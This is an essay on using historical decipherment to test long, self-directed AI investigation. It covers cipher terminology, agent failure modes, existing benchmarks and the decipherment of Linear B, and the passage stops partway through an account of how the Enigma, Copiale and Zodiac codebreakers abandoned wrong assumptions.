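# Historical decipherment as a test of long, self-directed investigation by AI

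## What is a decipherment, and why might it test a long investigation?

Decipherment is the recovery of a text that nobody can currently read, either because its writer hid the message or because knowledge of the script or language has died out. The work can take years. A solver counts signs, guesses a word and builds on the guess, and may have to discard all the work that relied on it if it proves wrong. Other people can often check the final answer. Decipherment is therefore a candidate for testing whether an AI model working alone on a long problem keeps track of what it has found out.

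Material is plentiful. Láng's *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology* gives an estimate that encrypted messages make up about one per cent of surviving handwritten sources, and the DECODE database of historical ciphers and keys holds more than ten thousand items. Many are easy to read because the original recipient wrote the solution above the cipher characters, but hundreds remain unsolved.

### Ciphers and codes

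In *What is the Code for the Code?*, Mikhalev, Kopal and colleagues propose common terms for the study of historical ciphers, using ALL IS WELL as their sample message. The readable message is the plaintext, and its encrypted form is the ciphertext. A cipher is the set of rules for converting between the two. The key is the secret information those rules need, which in most historical systems is a table of symbol values. For example, an invented table might give A as 11, E as 40, I as 34, L as 27, S as 52 and W as 68. The first row below uses this table, and the later rows use more elaborate systems.

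| System | ALL IS WELL becomes |
|---|---|
| Simple substitution | 11 27 27 34 52 68 40 27 27 |
| Homophonic substitution | 11 27 31 34 52 68 40 74 85 |
| The same, with 90 and 96 as nulls | 11 90 27 31 34 52 96 68 40 74 85 |
| Nomenclator, with 212 for WELL | 11 27 31 34 52 212 |
| Code | 4071 |

In the first row, 27 appears four times in nine places, which is a weakness because every language uses some letters more than others. Arabic scholars were exploiting this more than 1,200 years ago. Homophonic substitution, which Láng dates to the fifteenth century, hides the pattern by giving a common letter several symbols. Nulls are meaningless symbols added to mislead. A nomenclator mixes a letter cipher with symbols for syllables, names and common words, and could run to hundreds of symbols. A code replaces whole words or phrases, so the solver can't count the letters behind 4071 and needs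 the codebook or enough context to guess.

A crib is a word or phrase that the solver guesses is in the plaintext. Amateurs broke the first cipher of the Zodiac Killer, an American murderer who wrote encrypted letters, by looking for the pattern of the word "kill". In the first row of the table, a solver might try WELL at the end, where the last two numbers match. That fixes W, E and L, and the opening becomes a blank, two Ls and two more blanks. Both ALL IS WELL and ILL AS WELL fit, since they differ only in swapping A and I.

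Those nine numbers can't show which of the two readings is right, but a second message in the same key can. The right table turns 11 27 27 34 40 52 52 11 34 27 into ALLIES SAIL, while the wrong one gives ILLAES SIAL. Text that a tester keeps from the solver and later uses for this kind of check is called held-out text. The homophonic row is even more ambiguous because all nine of its numbers are different, so SEND MONEY fits it just as well. The unicity distance is the approximate length beyond which codebreakers expect only one sensible solution, and nine symbols are far too few to reach it.

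Some writers use "decipherment" to mean reading a message with the key, others to mean breaking it without one, and others to mean both, so Mikhalev and colleagues would rather drop the word. Only breaking a message without the key is of interest for a test.

### Unread scripts

The main difference between deciphering a script and breaking a cipher is that ancient scribes were mostly not trying to hide anything. Their writing keeps its redundancy, the regularities of sound and spelling that let a reader fill in a missing sign. Cipher designers try to remove this redundancy. But a codebreaker usually knows the language of the message or can guess it from a short list, while the language behind an ancient script may also be lost.

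Gelb's 1974 article *Records, Writing, and Decipherment*, in the journal Visible Language, distinguishes four cases according to whether the script and the language are known.

- **Known script, known language.** This corresponds to plaintext. Punic inscriptions in Greek or Latin letters are an example, and a useful one, since they supply vowels that normal Phoenician writing leaves out.
- **Unknown script, known language.** Ugaritic, from the Syrian coast, has about thirty signs, and scholars could reasonably assume a Semitic language close to Phoenician and Hebrew. The problem is then much like the first row of the table. Linear B, the Bronze Age script that turned out to record Greek, also belongs here.
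- **Known script, unknown language.** Scholars can pronounce Etruscan and list its recurring endings, yet they understand little of it.
- **Unknown script, unknown language.** Cretan hieroglyphic may record a language with no known relatives. Gelb thought a case like this beyond decipherment if no outside information could be brought to bear.

A solver may not know at the start whether an unknown script records a known language. The Cypriote syllabary looked like an unknown script for an unknown language until an inscription in Cypriote and Phoenician let scholars begin to decipher it. The language was Greek, which the syllabary's spelling rules had disguised.

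Gelb's own scheme led him to the wrong conclusion about the Maya script. He held that a phonetic script must eventually be deciphered if its language is known and there is enough text. Maya met both conditions but had not been deciphered, so he concluded that it was not a full phonetic system. Scholars can now read about 85 per cent of the glyphs, according to an essay from the Long Now Foundation, and progress came once they accepted that the glyphs might record ancestors of living Maya languages. Gelb had treated other people's failure as evidence about the script, and an AI model that reads "unsolved" in the literature could make the same inference.

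### Losing the thread

An agent is an AI model that works in many steps, using tools and acting on what they return. A harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, time limits and instructions. A long-horizon task has many steps that depend on earlier ones, so the agent must keep early results and use them much later.

An agent loses the thread when it stops acting on what its investigation has already established or ruled out. For example, it might decode ALLIES SAIL, note that 11 must be A, and three hundred steps later read 11 as I in another letter. Lock-in is a related fault, in which the agent keeps an early hypothesis after the evidence has turned against it. An agent whose table swaps A and I would read ILLAES SIAL, blame a careless scribe and keep the table. The excuse is tempting because scribes did repeat and drop characters by mistake, as Láng notes.

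A tester who sees only a missing or wrong answer can't tell whether the agent lost the thread, lacked a skill, or ran out of time. An agent that has never heard of homophones lacks a skill, and perfect notes would not help it. An agent that is still narrowing its hypotheses at the deadline has run out of time, and might have succeeded with a few more hours. To call a failure a lost thread, the tester needs a record showing that the agent once had the finding it later ignored.

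Timeouts in particular are poor evidence that a task tests long investigation. In *Visual Cipher Bench*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave agents puzzles made of one to three line drawings, an offline computer and 60 minutes per puzzle. They then ran three models three times each on ten of the puzzles, with and without a one-rule hint. Without the hint, the agents solved 12.2 per cent and timed out in 51 of 90 attempts. When the hint stated the puzzle's core rule, they solved 51.1 per cent and timed out 29 times within the same limit. A control hint that described only how to represent the puzzle raised the score to 16.7 per cent. Many of the timeouts therefore came from not having found the rule. The agents were enumerating possibilities that the drawings could have excluded, and a longer limit might only have led to more enumeration. They lacked the skill to find the rule, but we learn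 little from that about whether they would hold on to it once they had it.

### The case for a decipherment test

The instructions for a decipherment task can be very short. A tester can give the agent a text and ask what it means, without saying which method applies, whether the text is a cipher or a code, or what language the original message was in. The agent has to choose its own sub-questions and decide when to abandon them.

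The solver also has no outside signal of progress. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) argues that modern cryptanalysis, the study of attacks on current ciphers and related designs, suits autonomous AI unusually well because it has exact goals and instant feedback, since a few lines of code confirm whether an attack works. With a seventeenth-century letter, by contrast, the solver has only the text. A half-right key gives half-readable lines, which are encouraging but, as ILL AS WELL shows, may be so for the wrong reason.

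Early decisions affect everything after them, and the first ones come before any guess about meaning. *Decipherment of Historical Manuscript Images* (2018) describes this problem in the Copiale cipher, an encrypted manuscript in which two similar marks might be one symbol or two. The transcriber has to choose, and the choice changes every count that follows. With scripts, the number of signs matters even more. By Gelb's rule of thumb, about sixty signs point to a syllabary and several hundred to a system that mixes word signs with syllables, so an error in the sign list can lead an investigator to assume the wrong kind of writing. An agent will do badly if it remembers its conclusions but forgets which of them were guesses.

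Last, a decipherment often produces a result that can be checked. Gelb preferred to test for repeatability, meaning that someone else should be able to apply the method to another text, ideally one the decipherer has never seen. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026), the historian Benjamin Breen lists what makes a historical problem suitable for current models, and he gives the most weight to whether a solution can be clearly proven or disproven. Much of the long work that people would like to hand to AI, such as a market analysis, doesn't produce a result that can be checked in this way.

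### The case against

The best-documented decipherments have published solutions. A model trained on a history of Linear B can produce the right conclusion, and even a plausible set of false starts, without investigating anything. This problem is called contamination, which means that a test's answer, or material that gives it away, is in the model's training data or in sources it can reach. The obvious remedy is to use new or unpublished ciphers, though this makes the test somewhat less historically realistic.

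The record also favours success. Gelb complained that popular stories focus on the moment of insight and pass over the routine labour before it and the greater labour after it. Failures are covered even less well. Long Now counts a dozen or so ancient scripts that nobody can read, some known from only a few hundred inscriptions. With so little text, even the most persistent investigator may fail, and a test that included such a script would penalise agents for the lack of evidence. But a test limited to solved scripts would include only cases in which persistence happened to succeed.

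I think automation is the most serious objection to using decipherment as a test of long investigation. Gelb estimated in 1974 that a computer had saved him several years of tedious work on Amorite, an ancient Semitic language, though he still wanted to leave the analysis to people. AI models now do some of the analysis too. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes how Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to solve a Napoleonic code of 1809 in six hours. Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, set Anthropic's model to work on 64 numbers printed in a book by Sir Thomas Urquhart some 370 years earlier, and had a proposed solution after 44 minutes without intervening. The security writer Bruce Schneier was not surprised, and remarked in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026) that AI is good at things that involve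 a lot of searching and testing.

The age of an unsolved cipher reflects neglect as much as difficulty, and nobody spent 370 years working on Urquhart's numbers. Solving a puzzle in 44 minutes also shows little about an agent's memory over a week. The example weakens the claim that decipherments have checkable endings, too, since a commenter under Schneier's post soon linked to a refutation of the solution. A usable test would need problems that search does not solve quickly and whose solutions can be confirmed more conclusively.

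### What exists already

No benchmark designed specifically to test long investigation through historical decipherment had turned up by early December 2026, but there are several related ones.

Some tests use short texts. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) covers nine encryption methods, with passages of up to 100 characters or of about 300. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) includes brief messages under an unknown cipher, modelled on an earlier public set but with different answers. *Reasoning Over the Glyphs* (2025) covers rare scripts and draws on puzzles like those in linguistics olympiads. These exercises are self-contained, so a solver has little to keep track of.

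Other benchmarks test modern cryptography. *AICrypto* (2025) combines multiple-choice questions, proofs and hacking challenges, and uses a simple agent only for the challenges. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) asks agents for working attacks. Claude Mythos 5, the best of five models, broke 85.7 per cent of the tasks in the benchmark's first tier. Agents working on these tasks get quick feedback, which a historical text does not provide.

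Visual Cipher Bench comes closest to historical decipherment. Its 40 puzzles are original, and agents get minimal instruction and no feedback before their final answer. The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, solved 26.7 per cent of them. Across all the models, only 5 of 870 attempts succeeded on the puzzles that required agents to induce a rule from examples. But Hong and colleagues made sure that every puzzle had a single answer and sufficient clues on the page, which an archive does not guarantee. They also stopped each attempt after an hour.

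## How was Linear B deciphered, and what did the work demand?

Palace scribes in Crete and mainland Greece used Linear B to keep accounts during the second millennium BC. Michael Ventris, a British architect, deciphered it in 1952 and found that the language was Greek. For the half century before that, nearly everyone who worked on the script had thought its language was unknown too. They had no parallel text in a readable script, like the Rosetta Stone for Egyptian, so they had to work out how the signs were related to one another before they could pronounce any of them.

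Researchers have since tried decipherment programs on Linear B. It can't serve as a test for AI models because their training data includes the solution, but the history of its decipherment is worth studying. Ventris dated his working notes and sent them to other scholars, mistakes included, so we can follow much of the investigation one inference at a time.

### The first fifty years

The archaeologist Arthur Evans began digging at Knossos, in Crete, in 1900 and found the first tablets a week later. In a report written in 1901, he recognised that many were accounts, that the scribes wrote from left to right with upright strokes between words, and that the signs probably stood for syllables. The total of about 89 signs also points to a syllabary. Pictures beside the numerals gave clues to meaning, and a word that regularly stands before the sum at the bottom of a list must mean something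 like "total", even if its pronunciation is unknown. Chadwick, a Cambridge classicist, joined Ventris in the summer of 1952. In *The Decipherment of Linear B* (1958), he calls many of Evans's suggestions sound but finds no clear plan behind them.

Evans believed that Knossos had belonged to a separate civilisation, which he called Minoan, and that its people did not speak Greek. One tablet in his collection suggested that they did. It showed rows of horses' heads, and in each row one head was smaller, had no mane and came after the same two-sign word. Both signs resembled signs in the Cypriote syllabary that would read po-lo, and the Greek for "foal" is polos. Evans rejected the reading with obvious reluctance.

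Evans had a reasonable argument that the language was not Greek. Many Greek words end in s, and Cypriote scribes, who had no sign for s alone, wrote se instead. Linear B has a sign that looks just like the Cypriote se, but it rarely comes at the end of a word. The language therefore seemed not to be Greek, unless the Linear B scribes had followed different spelling rules, which nobody had reason to suspect. In 1939, Carl Blegen found about 600 more tablets at Pylos, on the Greek mainland. Evans's followers suggested that raiders had brought the tablets from Crete as loot or had carried off the scribes.

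Few people could examine the evidence. Only 120 of the Knossos tablets were available by 1935, and Evans died in 1941 with the main edition unfinished. Ventris and Chadwick (1953) write in *Evidence for Greek Dialect in the Mycenaean Archives* that systematic study became possible when the Pylos tablets were published in 1951 and the Knossos tablets in 1952. The reasoning therefore took far less time than the 52 years between the first find and the solution.

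### Kober's groups of words

Alice Kober, a classicist at Brooklyn College, made the first methodical progress in the 1940s. She put aside the sounds and the identity of the language, and asked whether words changed their endings for grammatical reasons. In *The Minoan Scripts*, Kober (1948) described a pattern regular enough to predict a word's other forms. A word written ABCD in one kind of list would be ABCE in another, and a shorter ABX in certain positions on other tablets.

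Here is a group of words that fits the pattern, in the numbers that scholars now use for the signs.

- 08-73-30-**41**-36
- 08-73-30-**41**-57
- 08-73-30-**12**

The first three signs never change. After them, the short form has 12 where the long forms have 41. Chadwick compares this to Latin, where dominus, "master", has the stem domin- and takes endings such as -us, -i and -o. A scribe who could write only whole syllables would have to write these forms as do-mi-nu, do-mi-ni and do-mi-no. The last sign is different each time, but it always begins with n because the n belongs to the stem. If Linear B worked in the same way, a decipherer could infer that signs 41 and 12 begin with the same consonant and have different vowels, without knowing which consonant it is.

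Kober arranged the signs she had linked in this way in a table of five consonants and two vowels, and stated the three assumptions behind it: that each sign stood for a simple syllable, that the changing signs shared the last consonant of the stem, and that all the words took the same vowels in their endings. Since she could prove none of these, she wrote that the table had no validity. But she added that if someone could build a reasonably complete table this way, and its parts confirmed one another, that agreement might prove the assumptions. She held the theory of changing endings to a stricter standard, writing that "if more evidence is not found, it is wrong".

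She was equally strict about copying. In the same article, she corrected two misread words from her earlier papers and traced one of the errors to a misleading photograph. According to Palaima's *Emmett L. Bennett, Jr., Michael G.F. Ventris, Alice E. Kober, Cryptanalysis, Decipherment* (2017), she had placed about twenty signs correctly by the time she died in 1950.

### Ventris's grid

Ventris took up the problem at fourteen, after hearing Evans lecture. He first thought the language might be Sumerian but dropped that idea by 1940, when he was seventeen. He then favored Etruscan for twelve years.

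In 1950 Ventris sent a questionnaire to a dozen scholars and circulated the ten replies he received. Kober told him the questionnaire was a waste of time. He announced that this would be his last contribution because he now had a full-time job, but he then spent much of the next two years writing twenty Work Notes, totalling 176 pages. He relied on a new list of signs for these notes, compiled by Emmett Bennett, the American editor of the Pylos tablets, who had worked on Japanese coded messages during the war. Before Bennett's list, scholars had often confused similar signs or counted two versions of one sign as different signs.

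Ventris's main tool was what he called the grid, a larger version of Kober's table. Signs in the same row share a consonant, and those in the same column share a vowel. In August 1951 he listed 159 words from Pylos whose endings seemed to change, and used them to find links between signs. For example, the word for "total" is 05-12 in lists of men and 05-31 in lists of women, so 12 and 31 probably share a consonant. The group of words above already links 12 with 41, which puts all three signs in one row.

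Gender also helped show which signs shared a vowel. The words for "boy" and "girl" are written 70-42 and 70-54. If the language used one vowel for masculine endings and another for feminine ones, as Latin does in bonus and bona, then signs 12 and 42 share a vowel, and so do signs 31 and 54.

Other links came from spelling mistakes. One scribe began a name with sign 38 and corrected it to 28, which suggests that the two signs sounded alike. Ventris could also identify some plain vowels by their position. In a script like this, a vowel inside a word usually follows a consonant and shares that consonant's sign. A sign that is common at the start of words but rare inside them, such as 08, is therefore likely to be a vowel on its own.

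This is part of the grid that Ventris dated 28 September 1951. He had not yet assigned syllables to the signs, and those in brackets are later readings.

| | Vowel I | Vowel II | Vowel V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 41 (si) | 12 (so) | 31 (sa) |
| Row 2 | 30 (ni) | 52 (no) | 06 (na) |
| Row 3 | 73 (mi) | 15 (mo) | 80 (ma) |
| Row 4 | 37 (ti) | 05 (to) | 66 (ta) |
| Row 5 | 40 (wi) | 10 (misplaced) | 54 (wa) |

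Earlier that month, in Work Note 15, Ventris had predicted that once the grid was sound, a few syllables would be enough to fill in most of the rest. He was right, but he expected Etruscan to help him find them. In March 1952, in Work Note 19, he correctly worked out that sign 41 could mark a plural ending, then looked in vain for an Etruscan equivalent of what was a Greek ending. He had come even closer late in 1951, when he remarked that the Greek ending -eus almost perfectly matched the way sign 10 behaved at the end of words. He still thought Greek unlikely and went on making comparisons with Etruscan.

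### From place names to Greek

In the title of Work Note 20, written on 1 June 1952, Ventris asked whether the tablets were in Greek. *Cracking the Code of Linear B* (Nash, 2024) quotes him calling the note "a frivolous digression" and warning that the idea would "sooner or later come to an impasse, or dissipate itself in absurdities".

Ventris had not set out to test whether the tablets were in Greek, and he gave the note its title only after doing the work. He started from words of the kind Kober had grouped. They were not used like personal names, but they kept appearing in lists of very different goods, often in the same order. Town names appear in much the same way in the accounts of Ugarit, so Ventris guessed that these words were town names and that the longer forms were adjectives, as "Athenian" is to "Athens". Kober had not taken this step. *Linear Script B*, the 1952 edition of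 the Knossos tablets, names only one scholar who preferred to see place names in such lists, Bedřich Hrozný, whose translations Chadwick dismisses as arbitrary.

Ventris also needed a few starting sounds. He read sign 08 as a because so many words started with it. Sign 06 looked like the Cypriote na, which gave row 2 the consonant n. Sign 37 looked like the Cypriote ti, which gave the first column the vowel i. Kober had warned against such comparisons, with good reason. Ernst Sittig had combined Cypriote resemblances with counts of sign frequency, and only three of the fourteen signs he considered certain were right. Ventris ran less risk because a value for one sign also fixed part of the value of every other sign in its row and column, so a wrong guess would soon produce nonsense in many words.

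The place names then followed in a few steps.

1. Homer mentions Amnisos, the harbour of Knossos. Every sign had to end in a vowel, so a scribe would have written the name roughly as a-mi-ni-so.
2. Sign 30 is in the n row and the i column, and must be ni. Ventris needed a word with 08 at the start and 30 in third place, and found only one that suited, 08-73-30-12. If it is Amnisos, then 73 is mi and 12 is so.
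3. Since 12 is so, its column has the vowel o. Sign 52 is in that column and in the n row, so it is no. Sign 70 is in the o column too, and the common name 70-52-12 becomes "something-o-no-so". Ventris read it as ko-no-so, Knossos.
4. A third name, 69-53-12, could be tu-li-so, the town of Tulissos. Ventris called this less certain, because he had never managed to place 69 on the grid.

Bennet (not the Bennett who edited the Pylos tablets) also puts Amnisos first in the sequence in *The Geography of the Mycenaean Kingdoms*. The order matters because two of the three signs in Knossos already had values when Ventris tried the name, and only the k was new, so Knossos was partly a check on the earlier values. Tulissos was a much weaker check because he had to guess two consonants and a vowel.

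None of this showed that the language was Greek. Place names often outlast the language they came from, as the Celtic river name Avon has in England. Ventris next found a word that looked like "coriander", but the Greeks had probably borrowed the word from another language.

The grammar was harder to explain away. The group of words from Kober's pattern now read a-mi-ni-so, a-mi-ni-si-jo and a-mi-ni-si-ja. The Greek adjectives formed from Amnisos are Amnisios and Amnisia, so the readings match Greek if the scribes left out a final s. That would also explain why the sign thought to be se so rarely ended a word.

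Ventris could read the words for "total" from the grid without any further guesses. Sign 05 is in the t row and the o column, so 05-12 is to-so and 05-31 is to-sa, which are forms of the Greek for "so much" or "so many". The words for "boy" and "girl" required one correction to the grid. If 42 belonged in the o column, where Ventris had put 10, the two words could be ko-wo and ko-wa. Classical Athenians said koros and kore, but the other Greek dialects point to older forms, korwos and korwa. Moving 10 out of the o column also let Ventris read it as u, and the ending that had puzzled him in 1951 was -eus after all.

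Ventris gave up the Etruscan comparisons, the Cypriote spelling rules and a few positions on the grid. He kept most of the grid and the meanings he had inferred from context, because neither had depended on Etruscan. Chadwick concludes that the Etruscan theory did not hinder the analysis. Palaima argues that Ventris was forcing Etruscan values on the signs until the final months, and that Chadwick's orderly account created a "myth of inevitability". The grid of February 1952 partly supports both views. Ventris used Etruscan to suggest consonants for its rows and got many of them wrong, but most of the signs were in the right rows.

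Work Note 20 lists the things that still did not fit Greek. One was sign 78, which Ventris had earlier identified as a word for "and" that scribes attached to the end of another word, like the Latin -que. The Greek equivalent is te, which did not seem to match. The scribes later turned out to be writing an older form of te that began with a sound like qu. Linguists had already predicted that sound for early Greek, so the apparent mismatch became evidence for the solution.

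Ventris announced the decipherment to Bennett on 18 June, seventeen days after predicting that the idea would fail, and soon afterwards described it on BBC radio. He still had doubts, and wrote on 28 July, "Every other day I get so doubtful about the whole ...". By then Chadwick had heard the broadcast, copied the latest grid and spent four days trying it on the tablets. He found 23 plausible Greek words, including some Ventris had missed, and the two men had independently given some further signs the same values. This was a useful check by a specialist in Greek dialects, though Chadwick was using Ventris's grid on texts Ventris already knew.

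### The tripod tablet

More tablets, which Blegen had dug up at Pylos in 1952, provided a better test. They had to be cleaned over the winter, and nobody had studied them closely when Ventris and Chadwick finished their article, with values for 65 signs, that November. In the spring Blegen tried Ventris's values on the new tablets himself, and in May 1953 he wrote to Ventris about one of them, now known as Ta 641. It is an inventory of vessels with a small picture at the end of each entry.

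| Picture and number | Word, with Ventris's values | Greek meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Two three-legged cauldrons | ti-ri-po-de | two tripods |
| One three-legged cauldron | ti-ri-po | tripod |
| Vessel with four handles | qe-to-ro-we | four-eared |
| Vessel with three handles | ti-ri-jo-we | three-eared |
| Vessel with no handles | a-no-we | without ears |

"Ear" was the usual Greek word for the handle of a pot. The pictures on the tablet show what each entry is about even to someone who can't read the signs, and Ventris had settled on his values before he saw it. Blegen asked whether coincidence could be excluded. Chadwick called the odds against it astronomical, though he did not calculate them. It is hard to see how wrong values could produce the right number of handles three times and distinguish one tripod from two. The tablet convinced Bennett, who had been wavering for months.

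The match was incomplete. Three jars are labelled qe-to, which has no obvious Greek equivalent, although Bennett later suggested that it was an early form of pithos. One entry has the form for two vessels beside the numeral 1, which Chadwick explains as a slip by the scribe. He also admits that the descriptions of the tripods have too many possible translations. The tablet is therefore much stronger evidence for the sounds of the signs than for the meaning of every phrase.

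A smaller test followed in 1955, when Chadwick found the missing left edge of the tablet that Evans had linked to foals. The piece was in a tray of damaged fragments in the museum at Iraklion. The words on it were i-qo and o-no, early Greek for "horses" and "asses".

### The objections

Some scholars remained unconvinced. A. J. Beattie, professor of Greek at Edinburgh, suspected the argument was circular, since readers couldn't tell which words Ventris had used to find his sound values and which he had found afterwards. Chadwick admits the 1953 article was partly to blame. He and Ventris had left out the undeciphered grid to save space, and had not made clear that the Cretan place names came first. His main answer is that the same signs recur in many words, so a wrong value chosen to make one word Greek would spoil others.

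Critics also thought the spelling rules too loose. The scribes used one set of signs for both l and r, did not distinguish k from g or kh, and left out many consonants at the end of syllables. By one count, the sign ka could stand for as many as seventy syllables. In the 1960s the critic Young claimed that the same rules could turn English or Latin into plausible Greek, and told of an Oxford scholar who had turned the names of all his dinner companions into those of Greek gods. Palaima points out that Young gave none of those names, and that the rules do not turn the names of Young and other prominent critics into those of gods.

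Short words with no context can easily look Greek by chance. Much of the material has this problem. Chadwick estimated that at least 65 per cent of the usable sign-groups are proper names, and a reader can often fit several Greek names to the same signs. Words beside a picture leave far less room for choice, so a tablet can give good evidence for the decipherment even if many of the names on it remain uncertain.

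Others accepted the result with reservations. Pierre Chantraine, a leading authority on Greek, described twenty pages of difficulties but had no doubt that the solution was broadly correct. Saul Levin argued that the texts contained at least one language besides Greek.

### What the notes preserve

Beattie's complaint shows the risk of judging an investigation by its final report. The 1953 article presents the evidence for the solution in a convenient order rather than the order of discovery. The Work Notes show what Ventris believed on a given date and how firmly. On the September 1951 grid, for example, he drew the doubtful signs smaller than the others. Comparing that grid with later ones shows whether he remembered which positions were guesses and changed them when the evidence changed.

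Keeping every record of an investigation is not enough to show how the investigator reached her conclusions. Kober's surviving papers come to about 188,825 items, according to Ancient World Online's *Alice E. Kober Papers Online* (2012). Yet for more than seventy years nobody explained exactly how she discovered her patterns of endings, until Davis and Bronzo did so in *Deciphering Kober's Contribution to the Decipherment of Linear B* (2023), after extensive work in her archive. An agent's log could have the same fault if it recorded every search and count but not why the agent drew a conclusion from them.

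Ventris's predictions are informative even where he was wrong. He wrote that he expected Greek to lead to absurdities, but he followed the lead anyway, and within three weeks he had dropped a theory he had held for twelve years. Because he wrote the prediction down, we can see how quickly he changed his mind. A tester who marked only accuracy would simply penalise him for the wrong prediction.

However, no one person did all the work of deciphering Linear B. Kober and Bennett exchanged their copies of some 1,800 inscriptions from Knossos and 636 from Pylos. Kober died before the Pylos edition appeared, and Ventris built on what she and Bennett had worked out. A single agent that did all of this would be doing the work of several people. Ventris's Work Notes come closer to one person's investigation, but while he was writing them, other scholars were mailing him sign lists, criticism and new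 data.

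## How have codebreakers found and left their wrong assumptions?

Codebreakers have held on to wrong assumptions, as Ventris did with Etruscan, often about much smaller questions, such as how a drum was wired or whether a letter meant anything. Five cases are documented well enough to show what the solvers first assumed, what evidence counted against it and what they tried instead.

### Enigma's entry drum

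The Enigma was a German cipher machine with a keyboard and 26 lamps. When an operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard, which swapped six pairs of letters, then through a fixed entry drum and three rotors. Each rotor's internal wiring scrambled the alphabet. A reflector sent the current back through the rotors, entry drum and plugboard to light a lamp, and the operator wrote down its letter. The right-hand rotor moved one step with every keystroke, so the same key usually lit a different lamp the next time.

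The Polish Cipher Bureau tried to read the German army's Enigma messages in 1928 and gave up. In the autumn of 1932 it asked Marian Rejewski, a 27-year-old mathematician, to try again on his own. As Rejewski recalls in *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma* (1981), he had a commercial Enigma that the bureau had bought, dozens of intercepted messages a day, and the daily keys for September and October 1932, which came from French intelligence.

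The Germans' procedure helped Rejewski work out how the machine enciphered letters. For each message, the operator chose three letters and enciphered them twice, so the first and fourth letters of every message stood for the same letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth. Operators also tended to choose easy combinations such as aaa. Using these patterns and sixty to eighty messages from one day, he could determine exactly how the machine had scrambled the alphabet at each of the first six keystrokes.

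Mathematicians call such a scrambling a permutation. Rejewski wrote the first one as

A = S H P N P⁻¹ Q P N⁻¹ P⁻¹ H⁻¹ S⁻¹

Here S is the plugboard, H the entry drum and N the right-hand rotor. P is the one-letter shift that accounts for the rotor's step, and Q stands for everything beyond that rotor. The raised −1 marks the same part run in reverse. The equations for the other five keystrokes are the same except that P becomes P², P³ and so on. The French keys supplied S. If Rejewski also knew H, he would have six equations for two unknowns, N and Q.

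On the commercial machine, the entry drum followed the order of the keyboard, which began q, w, e, r, t, z. The military keyboard had the same layout, so he assumed the same wiring. He could then remove S, H and the outer shifts from the six permutations, which left him with U, V, W, X, Y and Z. By his equations, the product of one neighbouring pair determines the next:

VW = (N P⁻¹ N⁻¹) (UV) (N P N⁻¹)

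In other words, VW is UV with its letters relabelled. Relabelling can't change the lengths of a permutation's cycles, which are loops such as a becoming d, d becoming k and k becoming a again. All five products, from UV to YZ, should therefore have had cycles of the same lengths, but they did not.

Rejewski could tell from the mismatch that something was wrong, but not what. He suspected that the middle rotor had moved, which it did from time to time, so he repeated the work on messages from other days. The result was always negative, and the bureau again considered stopping. He questioned the entry drum only after these failures. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to wire 26 contacts to 26 others, so he could not try them all. He guessed that the wires might follow alphabetical order instead of keyboard order, and the first test succeeded.

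Rejewski placed this in December 1932 or perhaps early 1933. *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher* (Rejewski, 1980) says that the French keys arrived in December, so he probably spent no more than a few weeks on the failing test. The rest went faster. The Germans changed the rotor order every quarter, and September and October fall in different quarters, so the same method gave him a second rotor.

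British codebreakers were stuck at the same point for years. When they met the Poles in July 1939, Dillwyn Knox's first question was how the entry drum was wired. *Three mathematicians from Poznan* (2026) reports that his colleague Peter Twinn later called wiring it in alphabetical order "rather a silly thing to do" and said that nobody had thought it worth trying. Rejewski's wrong assumption was more natural, because he had a very similar machine on his desk. He concluded that buying that machine had greatly impeded the work.

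### The Copiale cipher's Roman letters

The Copiale cipher is a handwritten book of 105 pages, with about 75,000 characters and no gaps between words. Of its roughly 90 different symbols, 26 are plain Roman letters, and most of the others are accented letters, Greek letters and abstract signs. In *The Copiale Cipher*, Knight, Megyesi and Schaefer (2011) describe typing up 16 pages and then guessing that only the plain Roman letters carried the message and all the other symbols were nulls.

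They had some evidence for this. With the other symbols removed, the most common Roman letter made up 12 per cent of the text and the rarest hardly appeared, much as in an ordinary language. The team then used a program to try to read the letters as a simple substitution cipher in German, English, Latin and forty other languages, but none gave noticeably better results than the rest.

Next they assumed that all the symbols carried meaning and that the cipher was homophonic. They first tested their program on a homophonic cipher they had made themselves, and it identified the right language and deciphered most of the text. On the Copiale pages it produced nonsense in every language, though the German result was slightly better than the rest.

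That small preference was one reason to concentrate on German. The book was also in Germany and bore the inscription "Philipp 1866", whose double p is a German spelling. Stockholm University's *The Copiale Cipher* treats the inscription as an owner's mark and dates the manuscript to about 1730. The spelling was therefore evidence about a man who owned the book more than a century after it was written, and it pointed to the right language partly by luck.

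The team now worked mostly by hand. In German, c is nearly always followed by h. One of the cipher's symbols was nearly always followed by the same symbol, so they read the pair as CH. The most common group of three symbols began with that pair, so they guessed that it was CHT, which gave them T. They dropped any letter assignment that produced combinations that didn't look German. A chart comparing the symbols' neighbors showed that the five vowels with circumflexes appeared in similar contexts, and all five turned out to mean E.

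The team had values for more than fifty symbols when they reached a line that read CEREMONIE?DER, where the question mark stood for an unsolved plain Roman letter. "Ceremonie" and "der" are both German words, so the letter between them had to be a space. At the start, the team had discarded the symbols that carried nearly all of the message and kept ones that only marked spaces.

The frequency count had misled them because a writer who chooses freely among 26 meaningless letters will use some more often than others, and a count alone can't distinguish this from the uneven letter frequencies of a real language. They were later surprised to find that a colon doubled the consonant before it and that one symbol stood for the three letters SCH.

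### The Zodiac Killer's reading order

The Zodiac Killer's first cipher, a homophonic substitution of 408 symbols, was solved in eight days in the summer of 1969. In November he sent another, with 340 symbols in 20 rows of 17. It looked like the same kind of cipher, and most people who tried to solve it over the next half century assumed that it was. Oranchak, Blake and Van Eycke (2024) describe those attempts and their own solution of December 2020 in *The Solution of the Zodiac Killer's 340-Character Cipher*.

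One sign of a wrong assumption was that programs easily solved test ciphers that researchers had made with the same length and similar statistics as the real one. Van Eycke's program AZdecrypt can solve up to 200 homophonic ciphers a second, but it failed to solve the real cipher.

Counting repeated pairs of symbols gave another sign. Some letter pairs, such as TH, are common in English, and a homophonic cipher hides only some of that repetition.

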